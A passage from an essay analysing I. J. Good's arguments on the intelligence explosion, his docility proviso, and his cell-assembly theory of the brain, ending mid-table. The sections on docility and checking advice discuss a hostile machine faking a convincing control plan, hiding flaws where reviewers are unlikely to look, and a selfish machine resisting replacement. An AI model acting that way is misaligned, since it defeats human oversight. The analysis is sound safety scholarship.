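Near the end of the lecture, Good considered how much to spend on artificial brains, which depended on the chances of success. Assuming that somebody would succeed within a century, which he thought more likely than not, he guessed that a really useful one would take 20 years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or about 13 to 30 years. Open Philanthropy (2016) reads the lecture as apparently predicting both human-level machine intelligence and an intelligence explosion within a few decades. That is roughly right, but Good left open a substantial chance that neither would happen for a hundred years.

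Good saw the human cortex's roughly 5 billion neurons as a reason to doubt that machine intelligence would come soon. In favor of early success, he wrote that electronic parts might work a million times as fast as neurons within ten years. He also argued that evolution had been "extremely wasteful and blind", whereas engineers could choose intelligently between designs.

Good wrote that once somebody had built a good enough machine, perhaps for $100 million, people could set it to work designing a better one. At that point, he wrote, an explosion "will clearly occur". Machines would take over all the problems of science and technology, and nobody would need to work. The result might be a utopia or "the extermination of the human race", depending on how the machines handled the problem. He thought the important thing would be to give them "the aim of serving human beings".

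This goes well beyond Turing's warning of a humbled species. In the early 1950s, according to the University of St Andrews, Good had already joked that if he had gone back to pure mathematics he might have found something important enough for bad people to do harm with, whereas his work at GCHQ was pointless but harmless. In the lecture, however, the danger comes from the machines themselves, even if nobody misuses them.

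Good also expected the change to be sudden. He thought that a mechanical brain would probably not be much use until it was near a "critical size", a phrase that recalls the minimum size at which a lump of uranium can sustain a chain reaction. There would then be only a short time between having no very good machine and having many exceedingly good ones. For this reason he favoured work on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers. This work would produce useful results earlier, lengthen the transition and give people time to adapt.

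This was a practical proposal for reducing the danger, but Good offered little evidence for the critical size it depended on. By 1962 he was more doubtful, and thought that machines with "only a modicum of intelligence" and an enormous memory could be "fantastically useful" for finding information. If so, useful machines might arrive well before the explosion, and people might get some warning without arranging it.

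### From a lizard to Newton

Good's 1962 essay appeared in *The Scientist Speculates*, a collection he edited of what its subtitle calls "partly-baked ideas". He also wrote many of the other pieces, including ones on remote-control dentistry and explosive telepathic fields. The essay contains jokes, but he later defended the main steps of its argument at length.

According to Good, people at computing conferences used to say that a computer would do only what it was programmed to do, except when it went wrong. That claim was becoming less convincing now that programs could play draughts and prove theorems. One proof he admired shows that a triangle AOB, with OA equal to OB, has equal angles at A and B. It compares the triangle with itself in reverse, BOA. All the corresponding parts match, so the two angles are equal.

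Good expected better programming to produce rapid progress over the next eight years or so, but thought it might not be enough. Programming a computer in ordinary typed language would require nearly perfect machine translation, which in turn required a deep analysis of meaning. The machine might then need random networks like those in the brain. Its teachers would train it much like a baby, first through demonstrations, rewarding good responses and punishing bad ones, and later by talking.

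Good then noted that a baby is the product of billions of years of evolution, only about a million of them in human form. If time is any guide, more than 99.9 per cent of the work came before there were people. So he thought the main problem might be to build a machine with the "latent intelligence of a small lizard", which could not play draughts at all. A machine with the potential of a human baby would cost many times as much, but "a further small percentage increase in cost" would then be enough to match the potential of the baby Newton and better. People would educate this machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one.

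Good gave no reason to think that a Newton would cost so little extra. Newton's brain was presumably made of much the same materials as anybody else's, so the materials for a copy might cost about the same. But the engineers would also need to know what to change, and nobody knew what had made Newton exceptional, or how much of it was present when he was a baby. Evolutionary time doesn't settle the question either, because a million years, though short compared with the history of life, is long enough for natural selection to act on an enormous number of brains.

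In his notes, Good raised a related difficulty. If better brains are so easy to make from ordinary ones, why aren't people more intelligent? One possible answer was that a brain with too many neurons becomes impossible to organise, as a business or a country can when it grows too large. He preferred explanations that would not apply to a machine, such as that a larger head might make people top-heavy, or that neurons might already be as small as they could be without too much interference between signals.

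Good also reported a warning from R. A. Fairthorne that experiments on small networks might be misleading about large ones, as they can be in mechanical engineering. A bridge that stands as a small model can collapse at full size, because doubling a beam's length, width and depth makes it eight times as heavy but its cross-section only four times as large.

If Good was wrong about the cost, the damage to his argument would be limited. If a machine with Newton's potential cost ten times as much as one with an ordinary baby's, the explosion would probably come later, but it could still come, provided the machine could design its own successor. Good's argument depends more on that ability than on the low cost of a machine with Newton's potential, and in the essay Good assumes the ability without arguing for it.

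Good guessed that all this would happen in 1978. He expected the cost to be high, because the cortex has some 10 billion neurons with perhaps a hundred branches each, but thought the result would be "cheap at the price". He added that he might have overestimated the cost, since electronic parts would be much faster than neurons.

### One machine for the world

Good thought that at this stage machines would tackle the hardest problems of science, and medicine might advance greatly every month. But eliminating disease would lead to overpopulation, and efficient robots would put people out of work, so he wanted the machines to give political and economic advice as well. He thought people might listen if the advice was sensible and the machines came in impressive enough boxes.

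This would require machines with the right motives. Good considered the objection that a machine has no motives because it feels no pleasure or pain. He replied that a homing missile behaves as if it were motivated, and that perhaps machines could feel pleasure and pain after all. A selfish machine might not want to design a better one to replace it, so his solution was to let the machine improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger. That might remove its reluctance, but the machine would still be selfish and would now be more powerful. Good had said in the IBM lecture that the important thing was to give machines the aim of serving people, and enlarging a selfish machine does not do that. The essay does not mention extermination.

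The danger Good mentioned was conflict between machines. He thought that sooner or later there should be only one, under the control of the United Nations. If America and Russia built the first two, the machines could hold a summit conference, possibly by satellite, and would "presumably decide to connect themselves together into a single machine". He called this a possible route to world government and added, "Oracles of the world unite!"

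The idea has some merit. Suppose each machine values a world run entirely on its own aims at 1 and a world run on its rival's aims at 0. The American machine has an 80 per cent chance of winning a conflict, which would lower the outcome's value by 0.1 for each machine, whichever won. Fighting is then worth 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 to the American machine and 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 to the Russian one. If they could instead merge and divide the influence between their aims, both would do better than by fighting as long as the American aims received between 0.7 and 0.9 of the influence.

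But the two machines have to agree on the odds. If each thinks it has an 80 per cent chance of winning, each will demand more than 0.7 of the influence, and no merger can satisfy both. They also need assurance that the terms will last, because the weaker machine may be unable to enforce them after the merger. Good had just supposed that a selfish machine might refuse to be replaced, and such a machine could refuse to merge for the same reason.

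Wilks raises a similar question in criticising the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argues that there will be only one superintelligence. Wilks asks why several should not cooperate, since he sees good reason to think that cooperation, especially with equals, is a mark of intelligence. This is a better argument for peace between the machines than for a merger, because they could cooperate and remain separate, as countries do under a treaty.

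The two governments might also refuse to let their machines connect, since each would have paid for a machine to serve its own interests. If the machines could merge anyway, it is hard to see how the United Nations would control the result.

### If machine intelligence has a ceiling

Good allowed that he might be wrong and that machine ability might have a ceiling. Machines might translate languages and write music and poetry at great speed, but most of the work would seem uninspired by the standards of gifted people. In that case, he thought the main hope of an explosive development would lie in "specially bred men and women". He gave no details and did not discuss whether anyone should do this. Breeding people would be far slower than redesigning a machine, since each generation takes some twenty years to grow up. Good considered it "odds on" that there was no such ceiling, and suggested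 that if there was one, the bred geniuses might find a way to remove it.

In a note at the end of the essay, the editor raises another possibility, that some scientific problems are so hard that even a very intelligent machine would take a long time to make much progress on them. The editor's example, psychical research, is now dated, but the objection does not depend on it, because a machine that thinks a million times as fast as a person may still have to wait for the results of an experiment.

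## The 1965 argument for an intelligence explosion and its docility proviso

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) turned the intelligence explosion from his 1962 essay into a short argument and added the condition that the machine be docile. People still quote this part of the paper, though most of the paper is about the brain.

### The paper's history

Good first presented the material in two talks, at a conference at the Neuropsychiatric Institute in Los Angeles in October 1962 and at a meeting of the IEEE, the American electrical engineers' society, in January 1963. He finished a first draft in April 1963 and a slightly amended version in May 1964. In his note on these dates, reproduced in flyingpenguin's blog post *Good 1964*, he also thanked a typist at the Institute for Defense Analyses. So he probably wrote most of the paper in Princeton, although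 the title page places him in Oxford. It came out in the sixth volume of *Advances in Computers*, dated 1965, though some bibliographies give 1966.

The paper runs from page 31 to page 88. The argument takes up part of a section of about four pages, while the longest section, on groups of neurons, takes up twenty. Good thought that nobody could design the machine without understanding more about the brain, human thought, or both, so he considered the theory of the brain his main subject.

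Good found it curious that people seldom made his point about the explosion outside science fiction. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher Chalmers (2010) names John Campbell's 1932 story "The Last Evolution" as a forerunner. Chalmers also mentions a conversation, reported by Stanislaw Ulam in 1958, in which the mathematician John von Neumann spoke of history approaching "some essential singularity". But von Neumann was talking about the pace of technology in general, and Ulam's report has nothing about machines designing machines.

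### What the machine would cost and be worth

Good's 1965 paper opens with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." He expected such machines to create social problems, but thought they might also solve them, along with the older problems caused by microbes and by people. He was presumably thinking of nuclear war, since he gave the first talk on which the paper was based in the month of the Cuban missile crisis.

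To put a value on the machine, Good started from an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100,000 million to the world. He suggested that the machine might be worth a million times as much, or a "megakeynes", which is more than 100,000 years of world output at the mid-1960s rate. He was half joking, but was in effect treating survival as worth almost any price.

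Good thought simulating every neuron in a brain might cost $100 billion, at $10 for each of 10 billion neurons. He doubted that anybody would provide more than £100 million, a thousandth of a keynes, and joked that even this would be hard to raise without building the machine first.

Good also admitted that the sign of the machine's value was uncertain, because the human race might become redundant. This matters far more than the cost. Suppose a docile machine is worth one megakeynes and one that is not docile is worth minus one. If the probability of docility is *p*, the expected value in megakeynes is

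*p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1

With *p* = 0.6 the machine is worth +0.2 megakeynes, and with *p* = 0.4 it is worth −0.2. The £100 million is a billionth of a megakeynes, so it hardly affects the answer. On these assumptions, the decision to build depends almost entirely on whether *p* is above a half.

The British scientist B. V. Bowden had made a simpler objection on television in August 1962, that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man because it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that a machine with ordinary abilities would be a waste of money, but thought it fairly probable that twice the money would buy an ultraintelligent one. In 1962 he had expected that going from an ordinary baby to a Newton would add only a small percentage to the cost. Doubling is a more cautious estimate, but he gave no more evidence for it, and Bowden's objection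 would still hold if an ultraintelligent machine cost a thousand times as much as an ordinary one.

### The argument in steps

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". His argument from this definition fits into five steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity.
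2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design machines better than itself.
4. Those machines could design better ones again, and the result would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that leaves human intelligence far behind.
5. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

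The first step is true by definition, and few people would dispute the second. The definition is stricter than the argument requires, since a machine that was brilliant at designing machines but bad at poetry could start the same process. Whether anybody can build an ultraintelligent machine is a separate question. Good thought it "more probable than not" that one would be built within the twentieth century.

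The third step does not follow from the first two, which establish only that the machine is a better designer than any person. Chalmers fills this gap by arguing that if people designed the machine, and it is a better designer than they are, then it can design something better than they can, and therefore better than itself.

Even this assumes that people designed the machine's intelligence. Good expected to train large, partly random networks much as adults bring up a baby. Parents produce intelligent beings without knowing how to make cleverer ones, and engineers who trained a network might be in the same position. A machine that surpassed them as a designer might still be unable to improve on the result. Chalmers therefore requires that the machine come from an "extendible" method, one that people or machines can keep improving.

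### One person and all people

Good compared the machine with any one man, but it would take a large team to build it. Suppose that a thousand engineers produce the first ultraintelligent machine in a year, and that it does as much design work as fifty of them. Although it far surpasses each engineer, it would need twenty years to repeat the team's work alone, and adding it to the team would be like increasing the staff by 5 per cent. So the machine may be better than any individual at designing machines and still be far from able to replace the team that designed it.

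Good could have answered that machines are easy to copy. Twenty copies, or a single machine running twenty times as fast, would match the thousand engineers, and he expected electronic pulses to be perhaps a million times as fast as the brain's. But this answer relies on assumptions about price and speed that are not in his definition. If the first machine cost the £100 million he thought might be available, twenty would cost £2,000 million.

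Adding up the abilities of a team's members also overstates what the team can do. Fifty weak chess players conferring over a board will probably still lose to a grandmaster, because none of them can see the move they need. If building better machines depends on ideas that nobody on the project can see, a single machine could contribute more than the whole project.

Vinding's *When Machines Improve Machines* widens the gap with an argument from the writer Ramez Naam. People build new tools with an enormous collection of existing ones, and each new tool joins the collection. A machine that surpassed every engineer at designing chips would still need factories, instruments and suppliers to make them. It might design better factories too, but somebody or something would have to build them.

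### How much each machine improves on the last

Even if every machine can design a better one, the fourth step does not follow, because the improvements may shrink. Suppose the first machine has an ability of 1 on some scale, and its first redesign adds 0.5. The table gives the total gain if each later gain is half the previous one, equal to it, or one and a half times as large.

| Redesigns | Gains halve | Gains stay equal | Gains grow by half |
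|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 0.97 | 2.5 | 6.6 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 5.0 | 56.7 |
| 20 | just under 1 | 10.0 | 3,324 |

Every machine in the table is better than its designer. But when the gains halve, their total never reaches 1, so no machine is twice as able as the first. When the gains are equal, ability grows without limit at a steady rate, and when they rise, its growth accelerates. Good's argument does not establish which column would describe real machines.

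If each gain is a fixed fraction *k* of the one before, and *k* is below 1, the total gain can never exceed

0.5 / (1 − *k*)

This limit is 1 when *k* is 0.5, 5 when *k* is 0.9 and 50 when it is 0.99. Diminishing returns may therefore stop the growth only after the machines have far surpassed people. Some shrinking gains add up without limit. Gains of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on eventually total more than any given number, though reaching 5 takes 226 redesigns.

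The time each redesign takes also matters. If the first takes a year and each later one takes twice as long as the one before, ten redesigns with equal gains take 1,023 years. If each takes half as long, all ten take less than two years.

Good had defined "explosive" fairly modestly in a note to the 1962 essay, as far faster than anything that had happened before in any science. By that standard, even the column with a ceiling might count if the redesigns came quickly enough. But Good also argued in 1965 that the intelligence of man would be "left far behind", which requires the gains to add up to a large total, however fast they come.

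The economist Robin Hanson doubts Good's claim that an ultraintelligent machine would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion. In a debate published as a book with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Hanson argued that tools which improve one another usually run out of gains quickly. He cited Douglas Engelbart, who began building computer tools in the 1960s partly to help his own team build better tools. Engelbart was right about much of what computers would be used for, but his team did not pull far ahead of the rest of the industry. Good could reply that the team's tools improved while their brains stayed the same. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky treats the return on reinvested intelligence as the central issue and calls it an open problem.

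### Chalmers's version

Chalmers restated the argument to show what a critic would have to deny. He uses *AI* for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, *AI+* for one more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and *AI++* for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. His premises are that there will be AI before long, that AI+ will follow soon after AI, and that AI++ will follow soon after AI+, where "before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades.

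All three premises include the qualifier "absent defeaters". A *defeater* is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban or a lack of interest. Good had noticed only one defeater, which he took from a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it would lose its job. He answered, as he had in 1962, that the machine could improve itself instead.

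A machine might have a better reason to refuse to build a successor. If it cares about some result and can't be sure that its successor will, it has the same problem with the successor that people have with it. Improving itself instead doesn't obviously solve the problem, because its aims might change along with its abilities.

Chalmers fills the gap in the fourth step with his *proportionality thesis*, that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. The right-hand column of the table shows this case, with each machine one and a half times as able as the last. The thesis would be enough for an explosion, but it is a substantial claim about how hard the later problems are, since a designer who is 10 per cent better may face a problem that is 20 per cent harder.

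Chalmers also distinguishes the intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion", an idea Ray Solomonoff put forward in 1985. Chalmers imagines a machine that takes two years to produce another that is twice as fast and 10 per cent more intelligent. The next step takes one year, the one after that six months, and an infinite number of generations would fit into four years. Chalmers says that physics rules this out. If the growth stopped after a millionfold increase in speed, or about twenty doublings, the machines would be 1.1²⁰, or about 6.7, times as intelligent as the first one, so nearly all of the change would be in speed.

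The argument also requires a single scale of intelligence for comparing machines, which Chalmers explicitly assumes for simplicity. Good's definition doesn't need one for the first ultraintelligent machine, because a machine that surpasses everybody at every intellectual activity ranks higher on any scale. But the next machine may be better than the first at some activities and worse at others, so ranking those two does require a single scale.

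### Chollet's objection

François Chollet, then a machine-learning researcher at Google, rejected the idea of an intelligence explosion in his November 2017 essay *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*. Crivello quotes Chollet's summary of the essay in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*. Chollet holds that intelligence is always situational. In his view, a brain is one part of a system that includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture, and most human intelligence is in civilization rather than in individual brains. He argues that our surroundings currently limit us more than our brains do, so a better brain would not achieve much by itself. He adds that self-improving systems, including science, run into bottlenecks and in practice progress at a roughly steady rate.

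Some historical evidence supports him. People fifty thousand years ago had brains much like ours but made stone tools. Most of the changes since then have been outside the brain.

Yudkowsky answered within ten days in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). Chollet had complained that believers treat intelligence as a superpower that gives almost supernatural control over the environment. Yudkowsky called this a "good description of a human from the perspective of a chimpanzee". People and chimpanzees live on the same planet, yet a chimpanzee with free access to a university library would learn no physics. Only a certain kind of brain can build or use a civilization, even if civilization holds most of our intelligence.

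I take both sides to be right about

 the part of the system they stress, and Good's argument can absorb most of Chollet's point. The first ultraintelligent machine would not start in the Stone Age. It would start with our libraries, laboratories and factories, which are exactly the surroundings that Chollet thinks matter. What remains of his objection concerns speed, since experiments and building work take time however clever the designer is.

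Yudkowsky also mentions the fast recent progress of Go-playing programs, which came without any program rewriting itself. This shows that ability can rise quickly, but Go is an easy case because its rules are fixed and a program can play itself millions of times without waiting for a factory or a clinical trial. Chollet's comparison with science also has a weakness. Scientists' brains have stayed much the same throughout the history of science, so we can't learn from it what happens when the researchers themselves improve.

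### What docility requires

The fifth step contains Good's only safeguard, the proviso that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. "Docile" once meant easy to teach, but here the machine has to teach people. Good did not require it to be obedient in everything, and hoped that its answer would show people how to control it in other respects.

Even this condition is demanding. A method of control has to exist, and the machine has to find it, which it might fail to do even if it is cleverer than any person. The machine must then describe the method honestly and leave out nothing important. People have to understand the description well enough to carry it out, and the machine must not interfere as they do so.

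The method also has to work on the machine's successors. If each redesign independently has a 99 per cent chance of preserving docility, the chance that docility survives is about 90 per cent after ten redesigns and just under 50 per cent after seventy. So if the explosion takes many steps, a docile first machine is not enough unless it can make docility more reliable along the way.

It was natural for Good to leave the method of control to the machine, because controlling a machine is an intellectual problem and an ultraintelligent machine by definition surpasses us at those. He took the same attitude to other problems. In 1962 he had said that people need not work out how the machines would communicate with one another, because the machines would suggest a method themselves. In the 1965 paper he wrote of the principles behind later machines, "who am I to guess what principles they will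 devise?"

This reverses the order he had suggested in 1959, when he said the important thing was to give machines the aim of serving people. The builders have to do that before the machine is powerful. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion*, also want people to act in advance. They argue that a controlled explosion would benefit humanity enormously and an uncontrolled one could destroy everything we value, and they recommend ways to make a controlled one more likely.

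Asking the machine afterwards how to control it is circular. We want its advice because we are not sure we can control it, but we can rely on that advice only if we already trust the machine. A machine that wanted to escape control would also have good reason to offer a method and make it look sound.

The cleverer a machine is, the less we can learn from its advice about whether to trust it. Weight of evidence can measure this effect. Suppose a docile machine would offer a convincing plan 99 per cent of the time, and a clever machine that is not docile would do so 95 per cent of the time. A convincing plan then has a Bayes factor of 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04, and adds less than a fifth of a deciban to the case for docility. If the machine that is not docile were clumsier and could fake a convincing plan only 20 per cent of the time, the same plan would add about 7 decibans.

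The novelist and mathematician Vinge (1993) quoted Good's proviso in *Technological Singularity* and thought Good was too comfortable about it. He believed an ultraintelligent machine would no more be our tool than we are the tools of chimpanzees. The comparison is incomplete because chimpanzees did not design us, and designers may have some influence over the machine's goals.

### Checking the machine's advice

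The best defence of Good's proviso is that people may not need to trust the machine if they can check its answer. Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. Anybody can multiply 83 by 97 and get 8,051, but finding those two factors from 8,051 takes a lot of trial and error. Hut 8 was in a similar position every day. Finding an Enigma key took a roomful of clerks and machines, but a few lines of deciphered German could confirm a proposed key, whether it came from a person or a machine.

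If a proposed method of control could be tested as an Enigma key could, the circularity would disappear, because people would reject any proposal from a hostile machine that failed the test. Some parts of the problem may allow such tests. For example, a machine might supply a mathematical proof that a certain program never sends a certain signal, and a much simpler program could check each line.

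But a wrong key produces gibberish immediately, whereas a bad method of control may work perfectly until the machine is powerful enough to defeat it, so the only decisive test would come too late. A proof that the method works doesn't remove this problem, because it applies to a description of the machine and its surroundings, and that description may be incomplete.

Checking is also harder when the mistakes are deliberate. Reviewers have a fair chance of finding an honest engineer's errors, which fall more or less at random, but a hostile machine would put its flaw where they were least likely to look. Suppose they catch such a flaw nine times in ten. If they shut the machine down the first time they catch one, it has a 10 per cent chance of getting a bad plan through. If they treat each flaw as an innocent mistake and ask for a corrected version, it has a 65 per cent chance of succeeding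 within ten attempts. The value of checking therefore depends partly on whether people are prepared to stop, and they would be reluctant to switch off a machine they had been told their survival depended on.

In 1959 Good wanted a longer transition so that people could adapt. A slow transition would also let them test methods of control on machines too weak to do much harm. In a sudden explosion, they would have to check the first plan they were given, perhaps while the machine was already designing its successor.

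### Whether to build it early

Barrat points out that people who quote Good usually leave out both the opening sentence about survival and the proviso about docility. Chalmers's quotation and the one in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s* both stop just before the proviso. These cuts make the passage read as a prediction about technology, although the full version is advice to quickly build something that might get out of control.

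Good's opening sentence and his proviso are consistent. He opens by saying that people need the machine to survive, and in the proviso he allows that it may not be enough. Similarly, a patient may need an operation to live and still die during it. But Good also says the machine should be built "early", and a patient would want to know the risks of both waiting and operating before choosing a date.

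Suppose that without the machine there is a 1 per cent chance of human extinction each year, and that a docile machine would remove this danger for good. If people build the machine now, there is a 30 per cent chance that it is not docile and destroys them. If they first spend twenty years working on how to control it, that chance falls to 5 per cent. Building now gives a 0.70 probability of survival, while waiting gives 0.99²⁰ × 0.95, or about 0.78, so it is better to wait. If the yearly danger is 3 per cent, waiting gives only 0.52, and it is better to build now. The two choices give the same probability of survival when the yearly danger is about 1.5 per cent.

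Good's opening sentence therefore makes sense only if the danger from other causes is high, or if waiting would do little to make the machine safer. The first condition might have seemed obviously true in October 1962. The second is harder to defend, unless one accepts Good's view that the machine itself is the best source of advice on how to control it, since people would then learn little by working on the problem without it.

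Good's forecast at the end of the paper suggests that he was fairly confident the machine would be docile. He thought it more probable than not that somebody would build the machine in the twentieth century *and* that it would be the last invention people need make. By his own argument, it would be the last only if it were docile. If, for example, he gave the machine a 70 per cent chance of being built by 2000, he must have thought that, once built, it had a more than 71 per cent chance of being docile. However, he did not repeat the proviso in the forecast and may simply have forgotten it.

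## How the 1965 paper proposed to build the machine

In his 1965 paper, Good proposed training a large artificial neural network like a child and giving it artificial senses and limbs, but he offered no blueprint for the ultraintelligent machine. The designers would have to choose the network's basic quantities well, such as how densely to connect its neurons. Finding the right values by trial and error might take far too many experiments, so Good wanted a theory of the brain as a guide. Most of the paper is about how a brain might store words, recall them and represent what they mean.

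### Hebb's cell assemblies

Good started from a theory that the psychologist Donald Hebb published in 1949. Hebb proposed that when one neuron repeatedly helps to fire another, the connection between them grows stronger. Neurons that are often active together, for example whenever a child sees its mother's face, gradually form a group. Activity in part of the group then spreads to the rest and keeps circulating for a moment after the face has gone. Hebb called such a group a *cell assembly*. A familiar word might have its own assembly, and a train of thought would be a sequence of them. Good took each assembly to stay active for about half a second, so a ten-second sentence would need about twenty.

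In Hebb's original theory, neurons only excited one another. Another psychologist, Peter Milner, pointed out that activity would then spread until a single assembly filled the whole cortex, and proposed that neurons also inhibit their neighbours. In Milner's version, an assembly looks like a three-dimensional fishing net, with silent neurons in the holes. Good thought a brain could hold a much greater variety of assemblies if they did not all need this pattern, so he added a central control, an idea he took from the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield. A region deep in the brain stimulates the cortex when it is quiet and damps down whatever is not already active when it is busy.

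### What a subassembly adds

If each thought depended only on the one before, nobody could recite the digits of π, because the digit after a 5 is sometimes 9 and sometimes 3. Good therefore proposed that an assembly contains smaller groups of neurons, or *subassemblies*, that are more densely connected than the assembly as a whole. When the assembly tires and breaks up, some of its subassemblies stay active, typically for about ten seconds. They do not dominate the cortex, and Good suggested that they correspond to thoughts just below consciousness. The next assembly to fire depends on the senses, the present assembly and all the subassemblies still active from earlier ones.

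The mathematician A. C. Aitken could recite several hundred digits of π, as could the songwriter Tom Lehrer. In Good's theory, each digit would have an assembly whose subassemblies die away one after another. Which subassemblies are still active would depend on which digits came up recently and how long ago. After 4, 1, 5, 9, 2, 6, the active subassemblies would set off the assembly for 5. This works for 500 digits as long as no run of six occurs twice with different digits after it. That assumption is reasonable, because there is only about a 12 per cent chance that any run of six occurs twice among 500 random digits. The theory also implies that a reciter who slows down too much will get lost, because the traces of earlier digits will have faded. Good saw that the slowest workable pace would therefore give information about how long subassemblies last.

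On this theory, the association between two ideas consists largely of the subassemblies they share. Good guessed that an assembly occupies about a thirtieth of the cortex. He took the figure from the overlapping punched-card codes he had described to IBM, which used twenty index terms for each item because twenty questions make a fair game. Two unrelated assemblies would then share 1/900 of the cortex, or about 5.6 million of its 5 billion neurons. If the two occur close together, the connections among those neurons grow stronger and can form new subassemblies. Three unrelated assemblies share about 185,000 neurons, but six share only about seven, and seven usually share none. The brain could therefore register combinations of up to about six things. Good did not consider this much of a handicap, because statisticians also seldom need more complicated combinations.

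In Good's account, memories fade because connections change strength by chance. A connection that has just helped to fire a neuron has a small probability of strengthening by one step, and an unused one has a small probability of weakening by one step. An old memory gradually loses its weaker subassemblies and becomes less detailed.

Good explained abstraction through shared associations. Buses and ferries are both associated with fares and passengers, so thinking of a bus slightly activates the assembly for a ferry. In time a new assembly may form for the whole group, perhaps with the help of the word "vehicle". The earlier activity was too weak to be conscious, so the new idea would seem to come as a flash of inspiration.

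The subassembly theory explains all this rather easily, because if a memory lasts longer than expected, one can always suppose it depends on still smaller groups with longer lives. Milner's theory of "primed" neurons, which have received some stimulation but not enough to fire, accounted for many of the same facts, and Good suggested that the brain might use both mechanisms. He warned against "Ockham's lobotomy", which meant accepting the simplest theory too readily. That is sensible advice about brains, but it makes the subassembly theory hard to refute.

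### Cleaning up a signal

Good described the firing of an assembly as a kind of *regeneration*, a communications engineering term for when a relay receives a blurred pulse and sends out a clean one in its place. Suppose a line carries 0 as zero volts and 1 as one volt, and each of 25 stages adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 volt. If the stages simply pass the signal on, the standard deviation grows to 0.5 volt and about one digit in six arrives wrong. If each stage sends out a clean 0 or 1 instead, only about one digit in 140,000 does.

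Good thought that listeners do something similar with speech. They replace a sound with a phoneme, a group of phonemes with a word, and a sentence with its meaning. At each stage they have less to remember and process. But they also lose information, and a wrong choice at an early stage can spoil the later ones.

To reduce this risk, Good proposed *probabilistic regeneration*, which passes on the probability of each possibility. Say a listener hears a sound that is "b" with probability 0.55 and "p" with probability 0.45, followed by "in". Choosing the more likely sound gives "bin". But if the sentence is about sewing, and "pin" is twenty times as likely as "bin" in that context, Bayes' theorem gives "pin" a probability of 0.94. Good mentioned that people selling a speech synthesizer exploit this effect by telling the audience in advance what it will say, so that everyone finds it easy to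 understand.

A listener with unlimited resources would do best to keep the whole signal. Regeneration makes sense because handling information takes time and effort. Good proposed type II rationality for the same reason. He expected a machine to do best with a mixture of definite choices and probabilities.

### The economy of meaning

Good regarded meaning as the last stage of regeneration. People may remember for years what somebody told them, but they seldom remember the wording. He supposed each proposition could be worded in a hundred ways. A brain that stored every wording separately would then need 100 × 100 = 10,000 links to connect two propositions, but only one if it stored their meanings.

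Good's figure of 100 wordings per proposition was a pure guess, and his calculation leaves out the links from wordings to meanings. Suppose there are 1,000 propositions, each with links to 50 others. Storing every wording separately takes 500 million links. Storing meanings takes 150,000, of which 50,000 connect propositions to each other and 100,000 connect wordings to propositions. His argument therefore still holds with the missing links included, since storing wordings separately takes more than 3,000 times as many links.

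Good also tried to measure the meaning of a statement by its effect on what the hearer thinks next. For each assembly that might fire, he compared its probability after the person hears that the statement is true with its probability after they hear that it is false:

log [P(assembly fires | told it is true) / P(assembly fires | told it is false)]

This is a weight of evidence. If the assembly for "umbrella" has a probability of 0.2 after the statement that it is raining, and 0.02 after the statement that it is dry, the weight is 10 decibans. The full meaning is the set of such weights for every assembly and every earlier train of thought.

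Good rejected the obvious alternative of comparing being told that it is raining with being told nothing, because he thought a person's degree of belief in a statement should have little to do with its meaning. Under that comparison, somebody already 95 per cent sure of rain would get only 0.2 of a deciban from the statement, while somebody 10 per cent sure would get 7.2.

Good's own measure of meaning oddly implies that if rain always reminds a man of his school, the school is part of what "it is raining" means. Good accepted this as the statement's *subjective* meaning, and thought one might get closer to its literal meaning by considering only "literal-minded" people and robots.

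### Why the machine would be "ultraparallel"

Good expected large computers to reach a billion pulses a second by 1980, but he thought the machine would probably need millions of units working at once. Even at that speed, a computer that handled one connection per pulse would take roughly 83 minutes to go once through a cortex of 5 billion neurons with a thousand connections each.

Good found another reason in how people recall things. He thought nobody could learn more than ten million statements in a lifetime, and a computer could already store that many. The hard part was finding the right one from a few clues. Neurons are too slow to search a lifetime's memories one by one, yet people often recall a name at once.

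He also argued from word frequencies. According to Benoit Mandelbrot's explanation, the effort of recalling a word grows with the logarithm of its rank, so the 10,000th most common word takes only four times the effort of the tenth. Going through a list in order of frequency, it would take a thousand times the effort. This is weaker evidence, because a serial search can be fast if the list is well arranged. Repeatedly halving an alphabetical list finds any of 30,000 words in 15 steps. However, that requires knowing the word's spelling, and people usually start with clues to its meaning.

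Good conceded that a machine made of reliable parts might need less parallel processing than a brain. To make the enormous number of connections, he suggested giving each artificial neuron a tiny radio transmitter and receiver. Two neurons would be connected if they were tuned to nearly the same frequency, and reinforcement would improve the tuning.

### Recall as a problem in probability

Good's statistics return when he compares recalling a memory to finding a document in a library. A customer supplies index terms, and the system should list the documents in order of their probability of being the right one. He measured the association between two events E and F by their *mutual information*:

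I(E : F) = log [P(E and F) / (P(E) × P(F))]

The ratio inside the brackets, which Good called the association factor, is the number by which learning F multiplies the probability of E. (Mutual information now usually means the average of this ratio's logarithm over all possible outcomes.) The weight of evidence comes instead from the factor that multiplies the odds.

Take an invented sample of 1,000 sentences:

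| | With "fare" | Without "fare" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
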